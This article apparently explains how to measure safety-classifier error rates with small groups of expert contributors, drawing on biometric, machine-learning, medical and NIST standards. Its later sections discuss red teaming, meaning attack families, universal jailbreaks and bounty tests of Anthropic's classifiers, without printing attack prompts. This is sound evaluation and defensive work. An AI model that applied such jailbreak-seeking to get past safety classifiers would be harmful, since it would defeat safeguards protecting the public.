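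Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, used simulations based on about three million mental-health visits to test how rarity affects the metrics of models that predict suicide attempts. The AUC's bias and the accuracy of its confidence intervals depended on the number of attempts in the data, not on how rare they were. About 1,000 attempts were enough for almost no bias and nearly correct intervals. The accuracy of the estimated true positive rate also depended on the number of attempts, and that of the false positive rate depended on the number of visits without an attempt.

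Minus and colleagues used the same data to train their models and to test them by cross-validation. A shortage of attempts therefore affected both steps, so their figure of 1,000 is not a general minimum for a test set. A developer testing a finished classifier might need fewer attempts. But the study included only one visit per patient, so 1,000 attempts meant 1,000 people. A set of 1,000 harmful prompts from 40 people would contain less information.

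### Why cross-validation folds are not separate tests

Cross-validation tests on every contributor, but it doesn't turn one group of 40 people into several independent groups. With five folds of eight people, each classifier trains on 32 people and is tested on the other eight. Any two training groups have 24 people in common. An unusual contributor affects the training of four classifiers and the test results of the fifth.

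Testers often treat the five error rates as independent results and divide their standard deviation by √5 to get a standard error. With so few folds, this standard error can depend heavily on how the people were grouped. If the two goats are in different folds, the five FNRs are 12.5%, 12.5%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. If they are in the same fold, the FNRs are 25% and four zeros, and the standard error is 5.0 points. The overall FNR is 5% in both cases, and calculating the standard error from the 40 individual rates gives 3.5 points regardless of the grouping.

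Repeating the whole procedure with new random folds makes the problem worse. A hundred repetitions produce 500 error rates, and dividing their standard deviation by √500 would make the result look extremely precise, although the data still come from 40 people. Repetition shows how much the result depends on the split, but not how much it would change with another 40 contributors.

The nested design with groups of eight trains 20 classifiers and scores each harmful prompt four times, giving 8,000 decisions. A tester should average the four decisions for each prompt, then calculate one miss rate per person and use the variance formula with n = 40. The resulting variance still leaves out some uncertainty, because the formula treats the people as independent although they helped train one another's classifiers.

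### Low false positive rates

The invented dataset's 2,000 harmless prompts are too few to support a claim that the FPR is at most 0.1%. Even with no false positives, the Rule of 3 gives an upper limit of 0.15%. The tester would need about 3,000 independent harmless prompts with no false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags two of the 2,000, the observed FPR is exactly 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.01% to 0.36%. On a million harmless prompts, that could mean about 120 to 3,600 false alarms.

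Under the Rule of 30, measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within 30% takes 30 errors, or about 30,000 independent prompts. According to ISO/IEC, 30 errors in n independent comparisons support a claim that the error rate is no higher than 41/n, so a claim of no more than 0.1% with that many errors would take 41,000 prompts. Forty contributors would each have to write about 750 prompts to reach even the smaller total. Both totals rise if false positives cluster in the prompts of a few people.

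A company can draw harmless prompts from its own traffic or a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead of asking the experts who write the harmful ones. Taking one message from each of 30,000 users would avoid most of the dependence between messages by the same person. If harm is rare in that traffic, reviewers need to check only the messages that the classifier flags, perhaps a few dozen, because the few harmful messages it misses would barely change the total number of harmless ones.

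The 40 contributors' harmless prompts are still useful for checking whether the classifier is just recognising how experts write. A developer could report two false positive rates, one for ordinary traffic and one for the contributors' harmless prompts. If these rates are 0.1% and 5% respectively, the classifier is probably reacting to the subject or style of the experts' prompts as well as to harm. Two thousand prompts are enough to detect a difference that large, even after allowing for a sizeable design effect.

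## What changes when contributors try to defeat the classifier?

A contributor who keeps rewording a blocked prompt until it gets through is attacking the classifier, and the biometric standard was not written to measure attacks. Clause 1 of ISO/IEC 19795-1 excludes error rates for people deliberately trying to subvert a system, and the introduction lists security among the kinds of testing the standard does not consider.

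The standard covers only impostors who present their own face or finger and hope for a match. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) treats such attempts as part of performance testing and leaves all other attacks to a separate part of the same series. It also notes that the rate at which fakes match is not useful for estimating the false match rate.

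A virologist who asks a dangerous question plainly is like an ordinary impostor in a biometric test, while someone who disguises the question is an attacker. A classifier with a low FNR on plain questions may therefore still miss many disguised ones. Some tests mix the two, because contributors who see that a filter has blocked them and try again have begun to attack it, even if the developer asked them to behave like ordinary users. The developer should report first attempts separately from retries.

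### The standard for fake fingerprints and masks

ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), is the standard for attacks on biometric sensors. According to ISO/IEC, the second edition, from January 2023, is still current. In a presentation attack, someone presents something to the sensor, such as a mask, to interfere with the system. Fakes made by the same method belong to one "species", even if they copy different people, so a species is the biometric counterpart of an attack family.

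The two main error rates have unwieldy names:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks from one species that the detector accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it treats as attacks.

The equivalents for a safety classifier are the FNR for one attack family and the FPR. This comparison is closer than the one with false matches and false non-matches because the errors also have similar consequences.

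ISO/IEC required a separate APCER for each species because species differ systematically and nobody can draw a representative sample of them. Small changes in the material, thickness or moisture of a fake fingerprint can change the result, so known materials alone produce tens of thousands of species. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the error rates still wouldn't apply to new materials.

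The introduction to 30107-3 gives an example of how an average can mislead. One detector catches 85% of the attacks from each of ten species. Another catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, or 90% overall. ISO/IEC considered the second detector less secure because anyone who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. It would be better only if something else stopped attackers from using that species.

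ISO/IEC also defined an APCER for the most successful species at a given "attack potential", which depends on the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. A tester can report one worst case for amateurs and another for specialists. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* (2019) also reports the APCER for the worst species. It averages that rate with the BPCER only to allow comparison with earlier work, and notes that this average is deprecated. The average, like the half total error rate, doesn't show which kind of error is common.

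The standard covers only attacks at the sensor. An attacker can also feed a deepfake directly into the software, which is called an injection attack. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* describes plans for a separate standard on those attacks.

### An example with five attack families

Suppose the 40 contributors again write 50 harmful prompts each, but this time try to get them past the classifier. Their 2,000 prompts belong to five families.

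| Attack family | Prompts | Misses | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 3 | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| All | 2,000 | 72 | 3.6% |

The overall FNR is low only because the test has few prompts from family 5. With 400 prompts from each family and the same error rates, it would be 20.2%. Real attackers won't stick to either mix of prompts once they find out what works.

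Now suppose five people wrote the family 5 prompts, ten each. The most successful person got all ten past the classifier, along with nine of their 40 other prompts, for a success rate of 38%. The remaining 15 misses in families 1 to 4 came from 15 other people.

| Figure | Value | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Overall FNR | 3.6% | How often attacks succeed if attackers use the families in the same proportions as the test |
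| FNR for the worst family | 96% | How often attacks succeed once attackers know about family 5 |
| Best single attacker | 38% | How often one person succeeded, including with families that rarely work |
| Contributors with any success | 20 of 40 | How many people got at least one prompt through in 50 attempts |

The result for the worst family matters most to a company deciding whether to release the classifier. The best attacker's results matter more for predicting what will happen after the company fixes family 5. An attacker who also got nine prompts from other families through may well find another weakness, while one who succeeded only with family 5 may not.

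The figure for the worst family depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between families. Combining families 3 and 5, for example, would reduce it from 96% to 11.4%. A tester should therefore define the families before seeing the results, which is easy for attacks built from a template but harder when people write freely.

Chance also inflates the highest of several rates. If the true FNR were 5% for all five families and each had only 20 prompts, there would be a 32% chance that at least one family showed an FNR of 15% or more. But the test may also leave out the worst family. A test without SAA prompts would have missed MTK's near-total failure on them.

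It also matters who invented an attack. ISO/IEC distinguished the creator of a species from the person who presents it to the sensor. If one contributor invented family 5 and four others copied it, the results show that the attack works for several people, but not that five people could have discovered it independently.

### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

AI companies often test their safeguards by red teaming, in which people attack the system on the company's behalf. Anthropic has published several such tests of its classifiers for weapons-related requests. These tests focus on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions.

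For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They counted 183 participants as active, meaning those who sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, using usage logs and participants' self-reports. None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

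However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for most companies.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a chemical-weapons version of its classifier for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported no successes.

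Four successes among 339 people is 1.2%, but the denominator is uncertain. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so the count appears to leave out anyone who tried that question and failed. Including those people would lower the success rate without changing how secure the classifier is.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. A universal jailbreak had to obtain answers to all eight. The table's 95% intervals are calculated from the published counts.

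| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0 |

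In an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system, which flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per hour is about a quarter of the first system's, but all four intervals overlap. If those two systems were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance of a result at least this favourable to the production system. That figure is too low, because the calculation treats attempts by the same person as independent.

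### What the biometric conventions would add

If the general standard applied to attack tests, it would require the number of participants and the number of attempts each made. It would not require hours of effort, but they are useful for judging attack potential. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines its error rates as shares of the attacks within one species, or kind, of attack, so a count of successes would not be enough. The vulnerability rates from Cunningham and colleagues combine every kind of attack.

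ISO/IEC also required reports to specify the type of attacker, the attacks tested and how much the evaluator knew about the defences. Sharma and colleagues told their participants how the system was built, which makes their test harder for the system to pass than one in which attackers have to guess.

A company can publish results by attack family without revealing how the attacks work. ISO/IEC allows a public summary to redact sensitive information, such as the recipe for a species. A company could likewise report an FNR of 96% for "family 5" and describe the attack only to the people who need to fix the weakness.

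Success is harder to define against a chatbot than against a locked door, because an attacker who gets past the classifier may still get a useless answer. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, but thought that many high-scoring ones were much less helpful than an unguarded model's. They also rejected an apparent universal jailbreak because it relied on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Rejecting it was reasonable for judging the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

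Companies may also want to rate how serious a successful jailbreak is. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft five-level scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from 0 to 4. The score depends partly on the damage an attack could do, measured by how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing capabilities and how many tasks it works on. It also depends on how easy the jailbreak is to turn into a working attack and how easily an attacker could obtain it, which resemble attack potential.

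Such a score can't replace an error rate, because it can change even if the classifier stays the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that helps find a software flaw is serious in 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

### Should past attackers take part again?

Cunningham and colleagues also tested classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red teaming. They used exchanges only from people whose attacks had never been used for training, the same separation that clause 7.4.2 requires in biometrics. But when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weighting that worked best on the test set. This would probably count as tuning under the biometric rule, although equal weights worked nearly as well for the best pair.

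Excluding past attackers makes sense when the test uses stored prompts, but in a live test it could make the classifier look safer than it is. People who have attacked earlier versions know the system and may be better at finding new weaknesses. ISO/IEC noted that a tester's experience and knowledge can significantly affect the APCER, the share of attacks that a biometric system wrongly classifies as genuine. A developer could invite both past attackers and newcomers and report their results separately, while keeping the past attackers' old prompts out of the test.

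### What 40 attackers can establish

People who sign up for a bug bounty are not a random sample of attackers, so one success among 40 participants doesn't imply that 2.5% of all attackers would succeed. If no participant succeeds, the Rule of 3 doesn't give a valid upper bound on the success rate for all attackers either. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that their participants represented only some of the possible adversaries.

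Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Similarly, SecurityWeek reported that a well-known hacker claimed to have got round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, despite extensive testing inside and outside Anthropic.

ISO/IEC accepted this limitation for biometrics. An APCER above zero proves only that an attack can succeed, and a different tester might get a higher or lower rate. The rates may not be reproducible in another laboratory, or even comparable across similar tests.

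A developer may want to compare versions rather than estimate how many attackers would succeed. If the same protocol produces fewer successes against a new version, that version is probably better. The protocol has to stay the same, however, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the bounty terms before testing the two-stage system. The four systems also protected three different chatbots, although the team argued that this made little difference to the comparison between the first two.

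Replaying old attacks keeps the test fixed. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the prompts from their bounty programme against several configurations. About 14% succeeded against the chatbot without classifiers, 2% when a classifier checked the prompts, and 0.5% when another also checked the replies. But replaying can make a newer version look more robust than it is, because nobody designed the attacks to defeat it, as Sharma and colleagues warned about their own improved classifiers.

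A fairer comparison would assign attackers to versions at random and let them adapt their attacks to the version they get. Suppose 20 of the 40 attackers get the old classifier and 20 get the new one, with the same questions, payment, time limit and feedback. If eight people defeat the old version and two defeat the new one, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the new version would be about 3% if the version made no difference. This calculation relies on the random assignment, so it is valid even if the 40 people are not typical of attackers. The result does not show that the new version would do better against more skilled attackers.

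Forty people are too few for this comparison when successes are rare. If four people defeat the old version and one defeats the new one, the corresponding chance is 17%. The developer can learn more by recording how many questions each person got answered, as Sharma and colleagues did, and how long each success took.

The time taken to defeat a classifier is easy to misread, however. Cunningham and colleagues reported that finding a high-risk vulnerability took an average of 33 hours in the two-stage system, and that the only one found in the production system took 30 hours. These figures leave out the time spent by people who never succeeded. If someone gives up after 80 hours, that is evidence that the classifier is hard to defeat, so the developer should publish how many hours each participant spent and when they first succeeded, if they did.

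## Would another reporting standard serve better?

Developers who want a standard for testing a safety classifier have alternatives to the biometric one. ISO/IEC also has a document on machine-learning classifiers in general, medical researchers have checklists for studies of diagnostic tests and prediction models, and NIST issued several guides to AI evaluation in 2026. Each handles something better than the biometric standard does, but none is as strict about keeping the same people from appearing in both the development and test data.

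### ISO/IEC TS 4213

ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers any machine-learning system that sorts items into classes, so it applies to safety classifiers directly rather than by analogy. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). ISO/IEC TS 4213 is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full International Standard. A full standard, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), was registered as a draft on 29 May and is due to replace it.

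Under TS 4213, the test data "shall" contain no samples that overlap with the training data. This binding rule doesn't require the samples to come from different people, so a developer could train on 30 of a virologist's harmful prompts, test on the other 20 and still conform.

People appear only in an example about a classifier that uses several recordings of each speaker to distinguish native from non-native Spanish speakers. The suggested solution to identity confounding is to keep all of a speaker's recordings on the same side of the split, even if the recordings differ. But examples in ISO documents aren't binding, and the general advice to prevent such leakage is only a recommendation.

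TS 4213 is clearer than the biometric standard about tuning. It forbids testers from using any information from the test set to adjust hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. It also warns that cross-validation does not assess the final model a developer trains on all the data afterwards.

The two documents differ on summary figures. ISO/IEC deprecated the AUC for biometrics, but TS 4213 recommends it where the ranking of items matters or where the two error rates are about equally important. For unbalanced data, TS 4213 favours the area under the precision–recall curve, a preference that *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* disputes. It also recommends reporting counts of correct and incorrect results at "representative operating points", but nothing in its reporting list is mandatory.

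The treatment of uncertainty would be a problem for small groups. TS 4213 describes nine statistical methods for comparing classifiers but gives no formula for several items from one person. One of these methods, the McNemar test, uses only the items on which two classifiers disagree. Suppose a second classifier misses 20 harmful prompts that the first one catches, and the first misses none that the second catches. If the prompts are independent, the chance of a result this lopsided between equally good classifiers is about two in a million. The test gives the same result whether 20 people wrote those prompts or one person wrote them all. If one person wrote them all, subtracting each person's miss rates as before gives a difference of 1 percentage point with an interval from −1 to 3, so the classifiers may be equally good.

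TS 4213 is much better than the biometric standard on disputed labels. Testers should report how they established the ground truth and how reliable it is. One suggested measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators' agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the earlier example, two annotators each called 2,000 of the 4,000 prompts harmful and disagreed on 240. They agreed on 94%, and chance would give 50%, so kappa is 0.88. But kappa depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are. If each annotator had called only 200 prompts harmful, the same 240 disagreements would give a kappa of 0.37. A tester should therefore publish the number of disagreements along with kappa.

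### STARD and TRIPOD+AI

STARD 2015 is a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a new test's results with those of an accepted reference test. A safety classifier would be the new test, and the annotators' labels would be the reference. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends STARD for comparing screening tests and highlights its items on defining both tests, timing, and the flow of patients through the study.

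The flow diagram would be easy to adopt. It shows how many people the researchers recruited, how many dropped out and how many have results. Timing matters less for prompts than for patients. But a company's policy on harmful content can change, so a developer should state which version the annotators used.

Under STARD, researchers should also include a table of the new test's results against the reference results, from which readers can calculate both error rates. They should report a measure of precision, such as a confidence interval, and distinguish cut-offs chosen in advance from exploratory ones.

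TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for reporting models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guidance to cover machine learning as well as regression. Under the checklist, researchers should describe how they used their data for development and evaluation. If the outcome requires subjective interpretation, they should also describe the assessors' qualifications, which would suit a dataset labelled by one psychiatrist.

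Both checklists cover what researchers disclose, not how they run a study. A team that put the same person's recordings in both the training and test sets could still follow TRIPOD+AI by describing the split. Readers would have to spot the problem themselves or use a companion tool, PROBAST+AI, to assess the risk of bias.

STARD also has a version for AI. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argues that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific reporting guidelines. The finished guideline followed in 2025.

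### NIST's guidance

NIST's guidance is the newest and least settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The guide's voluntary practices cover tests in which software gives a language model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, used AI 800-2 as a basis for its own guide in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still linked to the January draft of AI 800-2. The guide excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, but has useful advice on labels. It recommends that evaluators who use a model to grade answers check the model's grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

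According to Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft identifies two sources of random variation: the model's inconsistent answers and the choice of test questions. The draft also encourages evaluators to qualify their claims and to consider publishing results for individual questions.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), published in February, develops the statistics further. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

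The distinction helps explain what an interval for the invented dataset means. If a classifier always gives a prompt the same score and misses 100 of the 2,000 harmful prompts, its FNR on those prompts is exactly 5%, with no sampling uncertainty. The tester needs an interval only for a claim about other prompts or other people, and has to specify which.

NIST suggested estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's performance. It separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST tried this with 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often gave narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions. The estimates can also help identify questions that may be faulty.

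A developer could add a term for each contributor to a statistical model of the classifier's errors. If 40 people reworded the same 50 questions, the model would estimate the variation between people and between questions together, so the developer wouldn't need a separate interval for each. The model might be hard to fit if the classifier made only a few errors.

NIST deals with attackers separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from 9 November, classifies attacks by their stage in a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This gives testers a shared vocabulary but doesn't give them an error rate. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI). Uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's ability to do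 a task, compared with using, for instance, an internet search. They could show how much a classifier's misses matter, but they don't measure how often it misses.

### The standards compared

| | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | STARD and TRIPOD+AI | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2021, under revision | In force since 2022, replacement in draft | In use since 2015 and 2024 | AI 800-2 issued as a draft, AI 800-3 published |
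| Separation of people | Binding | Binding for items; people only in an example | Describe how the data were used | Warns about test questions leaking into training |
| Paired error rates | Binding | Recommended, as counts | Requested, as a table of results | Mainly about accuracy |
| Uncertainty | Must estimate it, need not report it; has a formula for several items per person | Should report significance tests, or their absence | Confidence intervals | Separates inconsistent answers from choice of questions |
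| Disputed ground truth | Deals with labelling mistakes, not disagreements | Should report reliability of labels | Define the reference test and describe the assessors | Statistical model can flag suspect questions |
| Adversaries | Excluded; ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks on sensors | Not covered | Not covered | Separate draft on terminology |

### The case for a binding convention

Any of these conventions could become binding if a regulator or a customer insisted on it. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether the results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility. Regulators could make the external validity requirement more specific by adding a rule about contributors.

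One benefit would be that readers could compare results across papers. Farinhas and colleagues reported an AUC for MindGuard, Nelson and colleagues reported an FNR and FPR for Verily's filter, and Mahapatra and colleagues relied mainly on the EER. Even if all three groups had tested the same classifier, a reader could not compare their results.

A convention could also prevent developers from choosing a flattering split. In the earlier example where two of the 40 contributors account for every miss, a random test group of eight has a 64% chance of showing an FNR of zero. A developer who tries three random splits and publishes the best has a 95% chance of reporting zero. Keeping the test contributors separate doesn't prevent this, because each split may be valid on its own. The developer has to commit to one split, the threshold and the rules for excluding prompts before seeing any results.

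Voluntary good practice has not been enough in related fields, as Saeb and colleagues found with medical papers and Georgiev and colleagues found with papers on phone swipes. But reporting guidelines seem to help, even when they aren't legally binding. In *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) noted evidence that guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know about them.

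Some organisations have asked NIST for firmer rules. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups asked NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination. They also recommended breaking down results by protected group, such as race or disability, for systems in high-stakes areas. The Princeton University researchers wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, not an optional setting. They argued that a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably. A pooled FNR has a similar weakness because it doesn't show whose prompts the classifier missed, though neither comment discussed separating results by contributor.

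### The case against

The most obvious objection is cost. If an expert takes ten minutes to write a prompt, 40 experts writing 100 prompts each would need about 670 hours in total. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science noted that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and advised balancing the number of test items against the budget.

The rule on separating people also increases the number of contributors a developer needs, because a developer who trains a classifier on the prompts it missed can't use the people who wrote them in a later test crew. If each release needs eight new people, 40 contributors are enough for five releases, and none of them can supply training data before serving in a test crew.

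An independent tester could use the same crew for longer by keeping the crew's prompts secret and giving the developer only the error rates. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that a NIST programme launched in August uses hidden data in this way, initially for image analysis. The developer would still learn a little from each result, so the tester would eventually have to replace the crew.

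Secrecy would also help with privacy, which is a bigger problem for small groups than for large ones. A country may have few virologists who work on a particular family of viruses. A report that lists each contributor's profession, language and error rate might identify some contributors, even without names. Broad categories reduce the risk but tell readers less about whom the crew represents. Publishing results for individual questions, as AI 800-2 encourages, might reveal who wrote the questions, and weapons prompts can be dangerous in themselves.

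A test that conforms to a standard may also give false assurance. A writer for Corporate Compliance Insights warned that once an assessment framework is established, people tend to treat its questions as boxes to tick. An organisation can then become good at proving that it completed an assessment without proving that it assessed the right risk. NFHA applied AI 800-2 to language models that recommend homes to buyers and found that even a well-executed evaluation can miss the most important harms if its designers choose the wrong thing to measure. Manual checks also found errors that the automated scoring had missed.

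Finally, a biometric convention is a poor fit for a system that enrols nobody. Developers would have to work out which clauses apply, and two developers might reach different answers, making their results harder to compare. NIST has moved towards tailored tests in another draft from August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations use to design their own assessments. This would help a developer whose classifier has unusual users or harms, but it would also let the developer choose the split, threshold and error measure that make the classifier look best.

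A convention could allow for both concerns by specifying what a report must contain while letting the developer choose the prompts and define harm.

### A completed report for 40 contributors

The sample report below combines the standards and uses invented results. In this example, the developer trained the classifier on other people's data, so all 40 contributors can be in the test crew. The third column lists the standard that handles each line best, and the last column shows how the biometric standard treats that line.

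| Line | Entry | Best source | Biometric standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 2.1, with no other filters running | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Mandatory |
| Tester and date | Developer's own staff, October 2026 | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Mandatory |
| Type of test | Fixed set of prompts | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Mandatory |
| Contributors | 40 people, each with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts from two sessions | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Mandatory |
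| Who they are | Biologists and chemists recruited through universities, writing in English; not typical users | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Mandatory |
| Separation of people | No contributor supplied data for training or for setting the threshold | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Mandatory |
| Separation of prompts | No test prompt is in the training data | TS 4213 | Optional |
| Exclusions | 43 people started; three withdrew, and the developer removed their 120 prompts before scoring | STARD | Mandatory |
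| Threshold | 0.62 | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Mandatory |
| When chosen | Before the test, using 30,000 chatbot messages from other people | STARD | Missing |
| Error rates | FNR 5.0% (100 of 2,000); FPR 1.0% (20 of 2,000) | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Mandatory |
| Other thresholds | At 0.50, FNR 3.1% and FPR 2.6%; at 0.80, FNR 9.8% and FPR 0.2% | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Mandatory |
| 95% intervals | FNR 3.6% to 7.0%; FPR 0.6% to 1.8% | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Optional |
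| Misses per person | 30 people with one, 10 people with seven | ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Optional |
| What the intervals cover | New prompts by similar experts | NIST AI 800-3 | Missing |
| Labels | Two annotators, who disagreed on 240 of 4,000 prompts (kappa 0.88); using the second annotator's labels, FNR 8.9% and FPR 4.9% | TS 4213 | Missing |
| Attacks | Not tested; contributors did not see the classifier's decisions | ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Missing |

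Of the 17 lines, the biometric standard makes ten mandatory and three optional, and it leaves out four. The line on separating people counts as mandatory because clause 7.4.2 requires the separation, although the standard's list of details to report has no entry confirming it. The line on when the developer chose the threshold is missing because ISO/IEC's advice to set thresholds in advance does not cover fixed test sets.

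The intervals use the adjusted Wilson method to account for who wrote each prompt. Eight people had one false positive each, and four had three each.

The main error rates use the first annotator's labels. The classifier missed 30 of the 120 prompts that only the first annotator called harmful, and flagged 12 of the 120 that only the second called harmful. Switching to the second annotator's labels therefore raises the misses from 100 (5.0%) to 178 (8.9%) and the false positives from 20 (1.0%) to 98 (4.9%). Both new rates are above the upper ends of the sampling intervals for the first annotator's labels. A developer who filled in only the mandatory lines could publish the 5.0% and 1.0% without mentioning the second annotator.
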